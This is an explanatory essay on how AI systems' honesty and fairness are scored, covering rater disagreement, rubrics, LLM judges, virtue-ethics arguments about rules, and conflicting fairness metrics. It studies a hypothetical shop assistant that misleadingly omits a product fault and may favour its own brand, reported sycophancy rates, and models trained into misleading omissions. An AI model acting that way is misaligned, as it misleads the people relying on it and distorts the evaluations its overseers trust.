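# Scoring Honesty and Fairness in AI Systems: Why Raters Disagree and Whether Rubrics Help

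## What it means to score an AI system's honesty or fairness

Scoring an AI system's honesty or fairness means reading its responses and giving them a number or label for that trait, much as a teacher marks an essay for clarity. For example, a customer might ask the AI assistant on a shop's website whether a certain laptop suits video editing. The assistant truthfully praises the laptop's fast processor but leaves out that the machine overheats under long, heavy work such as video editing.

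Three people then score the reply for honesty. One calls it honest because every statement in it is true. Another calls it dishonest because the customer will believe something false after reading it. The third can't decide without knowing whether the model had information about the overheating. If it had none, the reply is poor advice but hardly deceptive.

All three raters read the reply correctly, but they mean different things by honesty, and the word allows all three meanings. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, mentions the problem in a footnote. It says that honesty includes both stating only true claims and not causing false beliefs in the listener, and that these can conflict. When they do, Askell and colleagues would ask which conception is the most helpful and harmless for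 the assistant to satisfy. In the laptop example, that presumably favours the rater who considered the customer's beliefs, since the customer is about to spend money. But this approach decides one disputed trait by appealing to two others, and it doesn't address what the model knew, which was the third rater's concern.

Fairness is even harder to see in a single reply. Suppose the shop sells its own brand of laptop beside a rival's, and both overheat. If the assistant mentions the fault only when a customer asks about the rival's laptop, a rater might judge each reply fair on its own and see the bias only by comparing the two. In a paired-prompt test, the tester sends two requests that differ only in the side, group or person favoured, and compares the responses.

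### Raters, rubrics and LLM judges

A rater is a person or a model that assigns a score or label to an AI system's response. A rubric is the set of written criteria raters must apply, including what earns each score. Without a rubric, raters rely on their own idea of the trait, and even a short instruction can leave much to their judgment. For example, Askell and colleagues typically asked people to pick the more helpful and honest of two responses. Someone who found one response more helpful and the other more honest had to weigh the two traits, and the recorded choice does not show how they did so.

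A rubric for the shop's assistant might give a low score to any response that omits a fault relevant to the buyer's stated purpose. The rater who checks only for false statements would then have to give the laptop reply a low score, even if they still thought it honest. The rater who could not decide would still be undecided, unless the rubric also covered faults that the model may not have known about.

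Human raters are slow and expensive, so much of the scoring is now done by LLM judges. An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that uses a rubric to score another model's responses. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, describes one example. In a test on long professional documents, a model called GPT-5.6 Luna judges one criterion at a time. It receives the task, the answer and the criterion, but not the source document or the name of the model that wrote the answer. The headline result is the share of attempts that pass every criterion, and a secondary result averages the share of criteria passed. If the laptop reply met three of four criteria and failed only on the omitted fault, it would score 0% on the first measure and 75% on the second.

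Surge AI, which devised this test, uses a different judge and feeds in the documents differently, and Artificial Analysis warns that the two companies' scores are not directly comparable. The score depends partly on the choice of judge, even though this is a test of professional competence with detailed criteria for each task.

### Agreement and validity

Inter-rater agreement is how often, or how closely, different raters give the same response the same score. Researchers usually correct this figure for matches expected by chance. Validity is whether the score measures the trait it is named after. Raters can easily agree on scores that aren't valid. If the three laptop raters used a rubric that only counted false statements, all of them would count zero and award full marks. They would agree perfectly, but anyone who thinks honesty includes not misleading people would say they had measured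 accuracy rather than honesty.

It is less clear what disagreement between raters means. If there is a right answer about the laptop reply, then raters who give it opposite labels cannot all be correct, and we learn little about the assistant from a score that depends on who rated it. But if honesty depends partly on what a listener is entitled to expect, and reasonable people differ about that, then some of the disagreement reflects those differences, and a rubric that removes it loses that information.

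*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, presents a recent benchmark (a standard set of tests for comparing models) that tests whether AI models support or undermine the people who use them. The team turned ideas from experts and from 26 earlier benchmarks into 809 metrics, each pairing an observable behaviour with a note of whether that behaviour is good or harmful. An LLM judge then scored 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, and human experts reviewed some of the verdicts. The majority of experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the reviewed cases.

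That is decent evidence that the judge applies the criteria much as the experts would, but not that the behaviours add up to human flourishing, which is what the benchmark is for. The case for that depends on where the metrics came from and what happens to real users, so a higher percentage would not strengthen it.

Psychologists have long worried about the same gap in tests of human personality, and they say a test without it has construct validity. Serapio-García, who researches personality tests for chatbots, says in Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* that a chatbot can describe itself on a questionnaire as very agreeable and then behave aggressively in real tasks. Testers therefore need results from more than one method to establish validity. If the shop's assistant says it always tells customers about faults, the tester has learned how it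 describes itself, and should still ask it about laptops to see whether it mentions their faults.

### A lasting trait and a single response

Honesty and fairness are virtues, and a virtue in the ordinary sense is a lasting disposition. An honest shopkeeper tells most customers about faults in the goods on most days, even when this loses a sale. A rater sees only one response, or at best a batch, and has to infer the AI system's disposition from that.

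The inference depends heavily on which situations are in the batch. Anthropic measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, in conversations where people had asked its model Claude for personal guidance. The company's automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its positions when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. Sycophantic behaviour appeared in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to the result reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

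A tester who had collected only relationship questions would have reported nearly three times the overall rate for the same model under the same criteria. It is also unclear how to combine the three figures. One reader may conclude that Claude is frank about most things and has two weak spots, while another may think that frankness has little value as a virtue if it fails on sensitive subjects. More data of the same kind would not settle this disagreement, because the two readers differ over what the trait requires.

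More responses do help show what the model knew. The tester can open a fresh conversation and ask the shop's assistant outright whether the laptop overheats. If it says yes, it had the information, and the omission looks more like selection than ignorance. The tester can then vary the price, the brand and the customer's apparent expertise to see whether the assistant tends to omit the fault when mentioning it would lose a sale. Such a pattern would be evidence about the assistant's disposition in a way that the original reply could not be. However, the tests still cover only the situations that somebody thought to include, and many philosophers doubt that any finite set of rules could fully capture a virtue.

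### Who produces the scores, and why

The companies that build AI systems were the first to need such scores, because they train their systems on them. Askell and colleagues defined an aligned AI, meaning one that fits human preferences and values, as "helpful, honest, and harmless", a phrase that became common. They write that an honest AI should give accurate information and be calibrated, so that it is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. It should also be honest about its own abilities and, as far as it can be, about its internal state. They have no separate heading for fairness, and the closest they come is under harmlessness, where they write that the AI should not be discriminatory, whether directly or through subtext or bias.

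They thought honesty was more objective than the other two traits but called all three "at least somewhat subjective", and they held whoever deploys the system responsible for the definitions. In the laptop case, the shop deploys the system and profits from the sale.

In rough outline, people compare pairs of responses, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and developers use its predictions as the reward when they train the assistant further. The assistant learns to produce whatever the raters favour, so if they like the cheerful reply about the processor, the next version will write more replies like it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers reported that this kind of training improved honesty, though they believed they were only "scratching the surface" of the problem. The results on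 fairness were less good, as the trained models' gender biases correlated very strongly with those of the language models they had started from. The researchers also worried more generally that training might align a model only superficially.

People outside the companies instead want scores so that they know what to trust. In December 2025, the research organisation Forethought proposed public tests of "epistemic virtue", meaning good habits in handling and conveying information. Its *Design Sketches* (2025) envisages open tests for calibration, clarity, precision and freedom from bias, sycophancy and manipulation, with leaderboards that a journalist could read. It gives three reasons. First, developers improve what they can measure, so those who want to train more virtuous systems need a benchmark. Second, companies may have an incentive to make their products engaging, or even subtly manipulative,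 and public warnings would discourage this. Third, people choosing between systems could look up the rankings.

In "flip tests", a proposed form of paired-prompt test, the tester swaps which organisation or ideology is attached to a position and checks whether the model favours its own maker. The same method would expose an assistant that goes easier on the shop's own brand. In another proposed test, "pedantic mode", a tool would extract every claim that a careful reader could reasonably attribute to the model and check each against sources, with a penalty for wording that can be read as false. Whether the laptop reply fails depends on whether "this laptop is suitable" counts as one of those claims. There is a good case that it does, because the customer asked whether the laptop was suitable and the assistant responded with praise, but a rater would again have to decide.

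If developers get what they can measure, a benchmark that rewards the wrong behavior will produce more of it. Forethought recognizes this danger and suggests varying the methods from time to time so that developers cannot tune their models to a fixed target. It also argues that an imperfect test is better than none, which seems right as long as the imperfections are small or hard to exploit. A test that missed misleading omissions altogether could make matters worse by giving a high rank to an assistant that had become good at them.

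Several public scoreboards of roughly this kind now exist. A small one, *epistemic-bench*, gives separate marks for calibration, sycophancy resistance and other habits of an honest reasoner, and averages seven of them with equal weight. Artificial Analysis has added a much broader scoreboard, AA-PersonalityBench, to its *AI Model Evaluations*. It covers 30 judged personality traits, which the company combines into eight indexes, and 21 measured characteristics of how a model communicates. The company tests factual reliability separately with AA-Omniscience, in which a model gains points for right answers, loses them for wrong ones and keeps the same score if it declines to answer. Neither test fits the laptop reply well, because the reply contains no factual error and its manner is not the main problem.

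Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, argues in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* that chatbots now inform so many people that their reliability matters to the public as much as the accuracy of broadcasters or government statistics. It says that trust should rest on evidence rather than marketing, and that AI companies should not evaluate their own models. Its staff put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratically important questions. Full Fact published the first results, for 22 questions that staff annotated by hand, in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* in October 2026.

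The results were mixed. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. But several models described rules that apply in only one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, omitting caveats needed for accuracy. This resembles the laptop reply, but here an omission that might have passed as harmless brevity could mislead someone about their rights. Asking the questions daily also makes the scores a little better at measuring a model's disposition than a single round would, although 22 questions is a small sample of what people ask a chatbot.

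Full Fact's fact checkers and the LLM judge in ImpactBench are very different raters, but both work from written criteria. Such rubrics are the usual remedy when raters disagree. Whether they are a good remedy depends on whether they make raters agree more, and whether greater agreement makes the score a more accurate measure of the trait.

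## Why honesty and fairness resist exact rules

Aristotle doubted that written rules can fully capture a virtue, and the best-known modern argument for that doubt is McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). McDowell was writing about how people should live, not about AI. But if he is right, any rubric for honesty or fairness, however carefully worded, will give some responses the wrong score when raters apply it mechanically.

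### McDowell's argument

McDowell starts with kindness. A kind person acts kindly when the situation calls for it, because she notices that it does. She may think only that this is the thing to do, without having the word "kind" in mind. McDowell calls this ability a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, rather like a capacity to perceive, and he argues that the virtue simply is this sensitivity.

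A kind person must be sensitive to more than other people's feelings. Sometimes an action will upset one person, but what matters is that someone else has a right to it. To recognise such cases, she also needs the sensitivity we call fairness. Since any mixture of considerations can turn up in one situation, McDowell infers that nobody fully has one virtue without having them all. This is a problem for a rater who is told to look only at honesty. An assistant that gives a stranger someone's home address has told the truth, but whether honesty called for an answer depends partly on the resident's right to privacy.

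McDowell finds it implausible that any reasonably adult moral outlook fits into general principles that a virtuous person could combine with the facts of a case to deduce what to do. Aristotle said that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. McDowell adds that, however subtle the code, there will be cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". The person who wrote the code need not have changed her mind, because her view was never one that a formula could capture.

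So far this argument rests on experience, and someone could reply that whoever wrote the code stopped too early and should have added more exceptions. McDowell thinks this reply is appealing because of a prejudice about reason, that people can be consistent only if they are following a rule somebody could state. He argues against the prejudice with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein.

Suppose a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008 and insists that he is doing the same thing as before. His answers up to 1000 fit the rule as we understand it, but they also fit a rule of adding 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that. We only ever see a finite stretch of anyone's behaviour, which cannot prove that an inner mechanism guarantees all the later steps.

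Even the rule "add 2" guides only people who already share the practice of adding. McDowell shares our confidence that pupils will write 1002 after 1000, but he disputes the usual explanation of it. He quotes the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who traces our ability to go on in the same way to shared interests and feelings and a shared sense of what is similar to what. This can cause a kind of vertigo, because it seems too little to support mathematics, and people then console themselves by thinking of rules as rails already laid down ahead of them.

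If arithmetic depends on shared practice too, the lack of a formula for a virtue looks less like a defect. Suppose two people disagree about whether a remark was dishonest, and both run out of arguments until one can only say, "But don't you see?" McDowell argues that she may be right even if no formula could prove it, so the two aren't necessarily just deciding how to use a word. She can still try to persuade the other person by describing the case more skilfully or explaining the point of the concept. McDowell also recommends humility, because selfish fantasy distorts how people see such cases.

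The Wittgenstein example removes one reason for thinking that a complete code must exist, but it does not show that no such code exists. People apply "add 2" with almost no disagreement, and McDowell accepts that mathematics has no hard cases of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes a related worry. If the point about rules applies wherever people use concepts, it is not specific to morality, and a moral principle as secure as a basic rule of logic would be secure enough for most people who believe in principles. The case against a complete code therefore depends on the claim that exceptions will always turn up, and the main evidence for that claim is that nobody has yet written a code without them.

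### Rules that hold for the most part

McDowell had a fairly ambitious kind of code in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), many moral theorists of the time wanted rules that would determine the right action in any particular case and that even someone without virtue could understand and apply correctly. Many have since given up on rules that anyone could apply, partly because people who agreed on the general rules kept reaching opposite conclusions about controversial cases. A rubric for hired raters or an LLM judge has nearly the same aim, because it is supposed to work whoever applies it.

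The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse replied to critics of virtue ethics that virtues do supply rules, known as v-rules, such as "do what is honest" and "do not do what is uncharitable". These may help someone decide how to act, but they are less useful to a rater who is unsure whether a response is honest, because the rule itself uses the word "honest". The names of vices help more because there are so many of them. A rater can call a response hypocritical or indiscreet, which is more specific than saying it falls short of virtue.

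In *Virtues and rules*, Chappell complains that philosophers attack rules without asking what a rule is. A rule can be absolute or allow exceptions, and it can be vague ("be fair") or specific ("don't steal sweets from babies"). People may use it to decide what to do or only to explain afterwards why an action was right. Chappell draws six such distinctions and argues that the charge of mechanical rule-following is plausible only for a narrow class of rules, roughly those that are specific, absolute and consciously followed. The charge can fail even for these rules. The Roman general Regulus swore to return to Carthage if Rome rejected a treaty, and he went back to be tortured to death. Most commentators have admired him for following this absolute rule about oaths.

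Chappell also argues that every reason is a kind of rule, because a fact that gives one person a reason must give the same reason to an exactly similar person in exactly similar circumstances. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't help a rater much, because the next response will always differ from the last in some way, and the rater needs to know whether the difference matters.

Virtues may differ in how much they depend on rules. For Chappell, justice is largely a matter of working out what follows from rules, whereas love relies on them less. If fairness is close to justice, it should be easier to put into rules than kindness. Honesty is probably in between, because it is easier to say what counts as a lie than how frank a friend should be.

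Some rules also help define an activity. Chappell's example is bridle-making, whose rules exist for the sake of making bridles, but someone who works in soap bubbles isn't making a bridle at all. Jeremy Reid makes a stronger claim for moral rules in *Virtue, Rule-Following, and Absolute Prohibitions*. He argues that some acts directly show vice, and suggests that we can recognize them because we don't need to ask why the person did them before condemning them. His examples include fabricating evidence, knowingly misquoting a text and discriminating by race. If he is right, a rubric can include firm rules against some gross failures of honesty and fairness even if it cannot describe everything an honest or fair person would do.

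Some rules hold only when other things are equal, which puts them between absolute prohibitions and no rules at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on particularism describes two versions. Richard Holton thinks a moral principle contains an unspoken "that's it", so a lie is wrong if no other principle overrides the one against lying. Mark Lance and Margaret Little think lying is wrong in normal conditions, and conditions may be abnormal because the rule has lost its point, as in a game where deception is part of the fun. Their version better handles a request for a chatbot to play a spy in a story, since the spy's lies deceive nobody and no rival principle is needed to excuse them. On either version, raters still have to judge whether a case is an exception, and they may disagree about that while accepting the same rule.

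Christine Swanton goes further in *A Particularist but Codifiable Virtue Ethics*. She holds that virtue rules codify ethics, even though the reasons they express can count for an action in one case and against it in another. By "codifiable" she means that we can write the reasons down, though they apply only for the most part. This is much weaker than the code McDowell thought impossible, so the two views are closer than they sound. Sandis (2021), in *Virtue Ethics and Particularism*, offers a similar compromise, in which "be honest" can be a directive about character even though an action's honesty does not always count in its favour.

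The two views imply different scores for honesty. According to Miller's *Target Centred Virtue Ethics*, a review of Swanton's 2021 book of the same name, Swanton thinks that lying to a Nazi at the door can be right without being honest. For McDowell, a genuine virtue leads only to right conduct, so if the lie was right, honesty cannot have required the truth. A rater who follows Swanton would give the lie a low mark for honesty and a high one overall, while a rater who follows McDowell would have no reason to mark it down at all. Evaluations that score each trait separately fit Swanton's view better.

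Rubric writers usually respond to awkward cases by adding detail. Medical ethicists do the same and call it specification. For example, they turn "respect autonomy" into an instruction to follow the advance directives of patients who were competent when they wrote them. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, doubts that specification can be complete. He cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that the words in any rule leave room for interpretation. Furlan adds that when two principles conflict, someone must decide which to narrow, and the principles do not determine which. He also argues that the possible combinations of circumstances are infinite, so no finite principle could cover them.

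The argument from infinity is weaker than the others, because the rule "add 2" is finite and covers infinitely many cases. A finite rule would fail only if the exceptions had no pattern. Some defenders of principles argue that there must be a pattern, because otherwise wise people could not handle new situations so reliably. Their critics reply that wise people may well fail when a situation is new enough. Hart's point matters more in practice. McDowell makes a similar one in a footnote, saying that any general formula worth recommending will contain words that have hard cases of their own. A rubric that penalises "misleading omissions" will settle many cases, but raters can still disagree about what is misleading.

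### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Honesty and fairness may resist exact rules partly because of the kind of concepts they are. Bernard Williams called concepts such as cruelty and courage thick, and concepts such as good and wrong thin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* reports that he described thick concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". To call someone selfish is normally to criticise her, but the word fits only if she put herself before others in some way. Raters therefore have something to look for, which they would not have if asked only whether a response was bad.

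McDowell argued in later work that they cannot separate the two parts by looking for the descriptive features and leaving the evaluation to somebody else. He imagined an outsider who cannot even imagine sharing a community's moral outlook, and who tries to learn one of its moral words by noting which things people apply it to. McDowell thought the outsider would go wrong on new cases, because only someone who understands the point of the word can see what those things have in common. For example, a forged receipt, a graph with a doctored scale and a well-timed silence look nothing alike, but most people can see how each might be dishonest. Most people would not call a bluff at poker dishonest, even though it looks very like a lie.

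Other philosophers think that the descriptive and evaluative parts can be separated. Stephan Burton suggests that "selfish" means bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first. The description limits which instances could count, and the context determines which of them are bad. On this view, a rubric could state the descriptive part, such as "leaves out a relevant fact", and ask raters to judge whether this particular omission is a fault. Raters could still disagree, but over a smaller range of responses.

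"Honest" may not be a thick term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry mentions the view that it may be unclear whether the word is partly evaluative or purely descriptive. If it is purely descriptive, a rubric could remove much of the disagreement by defining the word, as a census can define "household". The uses of "honest" vary so much that each answer may be right for some of them. "Honest" meaning "not lying" seems closer to plain description than "honest" meaning "being straight with someone".

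An LLM judge is more like the pupil who writes 1004 than like McDowell's outsider. The outsider tries to get by with features that involve no evaluation, while a language model learns from huge amounts of text in which people praise, blame and argue about honesty. This is closer to how McDowell thinks pupils learn, from a few examples with some talk about why they are right. But like the pupil who writes 1004, a judge that matches people on a thousand test cases may still depart from them on the next one. McDowell bases our confidence in human pupils on a common human nature and a shared way of life, and we have less of either to rely on with a language model.

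### Fairness as a contested thing to measure

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the term "essentially contested concepts" for concepts, such as art and democracy, whose users keep disputing their proper use. Even people who understand the word continue to disagree, because each side can give serious reasons for its own use.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies the idea to computer systems. It starts from how social scientists measure constructs, which are things nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. Researchers have to choose observable facts, such as income, to stand for the construct, and each choice involves assumptions that may be wrong. For example, an artist with a large inheritance and few sales has a higher status than her low income suggests.

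Fairness is also a construct, and Jacobs and Wallach argue that it has several meanings that sometimes conflict. When people agree on what fairness means but disagree about how to measure it, they write, better data or a better model could help. When people disagree about what it means, the dispute is about values. For example, some hold that fairness requires treating similar individuals similarly, and others that it requires treating groups similarly. Even people who hold the first view disagree about who counts as similar.

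Jacobs and Wallach ask researchers to state which meaning of a concept they have chosen to measure. Some traditions in the social sciences require agreement on a single meaning first, but Jacobs and Wallach think this is impractical because people often need to measure concepts whose meaning they dispute. Their advice is sensible for anyone writing a fairness rubric too, although it won't satisfy a rater who thinks the writer chose the wrong meaning. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) has since applied their framework to the study of LLM judges.

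### When two standards of fairness conflict

A small example shows how sharp the conflict can be. Suppose a program screens 100 job applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 50 are qualified, and in group B, 20 are. The program accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Unqualified applicants | 50 | 80 |
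| Qualified and accepted | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 10 | 16 |
| All accepted | 50 | 32 |
| Qualified share of those accepted | 80% | 50% |

One rater calls the program fair because qualified applicants have an 80% chance of acceptance and unqualified applicants have a 20% chance, whichever group they belong to. Researchers call this error-rate balance. Another rater calls the program unfair because an employer can be fairly confident that an accepted applicant from group A is qualified, but one from group B has only a 50% chance of being qualified. This may hurt the 16 qualified people accepted from group B. This rater wants equal precision, also called predictive parity, which means that the same share of accepted applicants should be qualified in each group.

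Trying to satisfy both raters by raising precision in group B to 80% would make the error rates unequal. If the program still accepted 16 qualified people, it could accept only 4 of the 80 unqualified people in that group, or 5%, compared with 20% in group A. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) makes the general point that qualified people can have equal chances of acceptance and precision can also be equal only if unqualified people have unequal chances. Accepting all 20 qualified people in group B along with the original 16 unqualified people would raise precision only to 20 out of 36, or about 56%.

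The general reason is simple. Let *b* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified people whom the program accepts, and *f* the share of unqualified people whom it accepts. Then

precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups and neither is zero, precision must be higher in the group where *b* is higher. Alexandra Chouldechova proved this conflict in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan independently proved a related result. Both standards can hold if the groups have equal shares of qualified people or if the program never accepts an unqualified person, but groups often differ and programs make mistakes.

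Changing the cut-off does not remove the conflict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example in which a score means the same probability in both groups, but the predicted outcome occurs in 50% of one group and 30% of the other. At every shared cut-off, the group with the higher rate has more false positives and fewer false negatives. A separate cut-off for each group can equalise the error rates, but then two people with the same score may get different decisions, which will look unfair to anyone who thinks similar individuals should be treated alike.

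Chouldechova was studying COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Each side applied a different standard of fairness, and Jacobs and Wallach see the dispute as one about values that the mathematics made harder for the people affected to follow. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that precision, the standard Northpointe used, tends to matter more to decision-makers, while error rates, which ProPublica compared, may matter more to people deciding whether to apply or invest in their skills.

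This obstacle is different from McDowell's. Both standards are exact rules, so two raters who apply the same one will always get the same answer, but each standard has a good claim to be called fairness. A paired-prompt test does not settle which one to use, because a program could give identical answers whenever the tester swaps the group named on an application and still have unequal precision across the real applicants. The same arithmetic applies to an assistant that refuses dangerous requests, if the share of requests that are dangerous differs between two groups of users.

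### Four senses of honesty

No theorem of this kind exists for honesty, but people use the word to mean at least four things. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a knee operation, and it replies, "Most patients recover fully," when the true figure is 55%.

The reply is literally true, since 55% is most. A rater can check this by comparing the words with the facts and needs to know little about the patient, so literal truth is the easiest sense of honesty to put into a rule. But such a rule can be too strict as well as too lax. A chatbot that tells a ten-year-old that the Earth is a sphere has said something slightly false, because the Earth bulges at the equator, but few people would call it dishonest.

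The reply is also misleading if the patient concludes from it that almost everyone recovers. To judge this, the rater has to compare the facts with what the listener will probably believe, which varies by listener. A surgeon might take "most" to mean anything over half and not be misled. The laptop reply is misleading in this way too, at least for a customer who takes it as a recommendation.

Now suppose that physiotherapy works about as well as the operation, but the chatbot does not mention it. The patient asked only about the operation, and the chatbot could correct the recovery figure without mentioning alternatives. It is harder to say whether honesty requires it to volunteer the information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on virtue ethics describes an honest person as someone who treats "That would be a lie" as a strong reason against saying something, and who gives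 a statement's truth due but not overriding weight as a reason to say it. Such a person can be honest without being tactless or indiscreet. This suggests a firmer duty to avoid lies than to offer truths, but it leaves open how much to volunteer. The same entry says that practical wisdom, the good judgement that full virtue needs, includes not hiding a painful truth from someone who really needs to know it, and raters will disagree about who really needs to know what.

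A speaker is sincere when what they say matches what they believe. A reply can be sincere but false, as when the chatbot has learned a wrong figure and repeats it in good faith. It can also be true but insincere, as when the chatbot says that recovery is likely although its own information, which happens to be mistaken, suggests otherwise. Whether a language model has beliefs is disputed, so in practice a tester can only compare the reply with what the same model says elsewhere. In a person, honesty also depends on motive, so someone who tells the truth only because she fears being caught lying does not have the virtue.

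The four senses of honesty are usually compatible, unlike the two standards of fairness, so raters who hold different senses will still agree about a great many responses. If the chatbot had said that about 55% of patients recover fully and that physiotherapy does about as well, nearly any rater would have called this honest. Occasionally the senses do conflict. If the chatbot volunteered every possible complication, for example, the patient might come away with a worse idea of the main risk than a shorter reply would have given.

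### Agreement with and without a rule

Raters may still be able to agree without an exact rule. McDowell's account depends on people doing this, since pupils learn a practice from a few examples and then apply it to new cases in the same way as one another. Native speakers often recognize an ungrammatical sentence at once, though few could state the rule it breaks. Raters who have discussed a dozen evasive answers might agree about the thirteenth at least as closely as raters with a page of criteria, but only an experiment can show whether they do.

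An imperfect rule can still be useful. A rubric that gives the wrong score to one response in fifty may be good enough for a rough comparison between two models. The error matters more when a company trains a model on the scores, because training may make that rare kind of response common.

A rule can also produce complete agreement on the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach warn that two measures may match because they share a flaw. COMPAS counts new arrests as reoffending, a count that includes false arrests and misses crimes that led to no arrest. Its scores would probably agree with those of any other program that does the same, and the agreement would make both look better than they are.

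They describe a similar mistake in American healthcare. Some health systems wanted to offer extra help to the patients with the greatest medical needs, and measured need by the cost of a patient's care. Black patients had often had less access to care than equally ill white patients, so their care had cost less. In one system, only 18% of the patients selected for help were Black. The rule was clear, and any two clerks with the same cost figures would have chosen the same patients.

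## Choosing whose judgement counts as the standard

When two raters give the laptop reply opposite labels, one of them may have misread the instructions, or they may differ over what a shop owes its customers. The tester can't tell which from the labels alone, so she has to decide before the raters start whether they should give their own opinions or apply someone else's standard.

### Raters' own views or one stated standard

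*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls these approaches descriptive and prescriptive. In descriptive rating, people say what they believe, and the tester treats the results like a very detailed survey. In prescriptive rating, they apply one belief set out in written guidelines, even if they would judge the case differently. The better choice depends on the purpose. A researcher studying what people regard as hate speech needs descriptive ratings, while an engineer building a filter to enforce a platform's content policy needs prescriptive ones.

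Descriptive ratings show where people agree and disagree. Röttger and colleagues cite research in eight countries in which views of sexually explicit language varied widely, but people in all eight saw support for mass murder as very harmful. A survey about honesty might similarly find that people nearly all agree about forged figures but disagree widely about tactful omissions. The tester would have to say which population the raters represent and then recruit enough of them, which is expensive. One team collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. And since no label counts as correct, the tester can't tell a careless answer from a sincere minority view.

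In prescriptive rating, a disagreement means that either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines left a gap, and the task is to find out which. Written guidelines also let outsiders see the standard and object to it. In an experiment on hate speech, Röttger and colleagues found far more agreement among raters with detailed guidelines than among raters giving personal views. But somebody has to choose which belief the guidelines will express and write it out at length (Facebook's moderators had 300 pages), and raters still fill the gaps with their own judgement, as McDowell would expect.

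Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets in the field come from neither approach. Suppose ten raters receive only the instruction "Rate this reply for honesty". Some will give their own opinion, and others will guess what the company wants. If six of them answer "honest", the tester can't report that 60% of people consider the reply honest, because some of the raters weren't giving their own views. She can't use the labels to train a model in the company's standard either, because nobody told the raters what it was. Askell and colleagues asked for "the more helpful and honest" response, which similarly doesn't tell raters whether to give their own views or apply a set standard.

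### What a majority vote hides

Testers usually reduce the ratings of each reply to one "gold" label by majority vote. Suppose ten raters judge 100 replies and split 6 to 4 on every one, with the majority choosing "honest". Every gold label is then "honest", and an LLM judge that always answers "honest" matches them all. But it agrees with only 600 of the 1,000 individual ratings, and a report of "100% agreement with human labels" would hide the other 400. The raters agree with one another even less, since only 21 of the 45 possible pairs of raters on each reply (47%) chose the same label.

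A judge that reflected the split by answering "honest" on a random 60% of the replies would score worse on both measures, matching on average 60% of the gold labels and 52% of the individual ratings. Testing against gold labels therefore favours judges that always give the majority answer.

Majority votes also distort comparisons between AI systems. Suppose the ten raters split in the same way on every reply from a given system:

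| System | Raters who say "honest" | Score by majority vote | Average share who say "honest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 6 of 10 | 100% | 60% |
| C | 4 of 10 | 0% | 40% |

Four raters judge system B more harshly than system A, but both systems get a perfect majority score. System C, which six raters judge more harshly than system A, gets a score of zero.

The result of the vote also doesn't show who dissented. If the same four people object every time, they may share a coherent view, perhaps that omitting a relevant fact is always dishonest, and the score doesn't reflect that view at all. If the objectors change from reply to reply, carelessness or hard cases are more likely explanations. The tester can tell these situations apart only by keeping the individual ratings.

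### When one rater accepts two answers

A single rater may also find more than one label defensible. The chatbot's claim about knee operations, for example, might be honest to a surgeon and misleading to a patient, and the instructions may not specify which listener to assume. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It arises when raters lack context or the definition of the trait is incomplete. Under the usual method, forced choice, the rater has to pick one label anyway. Raters can instead mark every label they could reasonably defend, which gives a response set.

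Forced choice hides which other labels a rater would have accepted. If six raters choose "honest" and four choose "misleading", all ten may hold firm views, in which case 40% would accept "misleading". Or two may firmly think the reply honest while the other eight accept both labels and split evenly when they have to choose, in which case 80% would accept "misleading". Guerdan and colleagues prove that a tester can work back from forced choices to response sets (all the labels a rater would accept) only if the instructions say what to do when more than one label fits.

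Forcing a choice between labels affects which LLM judge looks best. Suppose one judge accepts both "honest" and "misleading" on exactly the replies where people do, but always picks "misleading" when forced to choose, whereas people usually pick "honest". It scores badly even though it matches people on which labels are defensible. A second judge never accepts both labels but matches people's final picks, so it scores well. A company that wants to flag every reply someone could reasonably call misleading should prefer the first judge, but forced-choice scores would lead it to choose the second.

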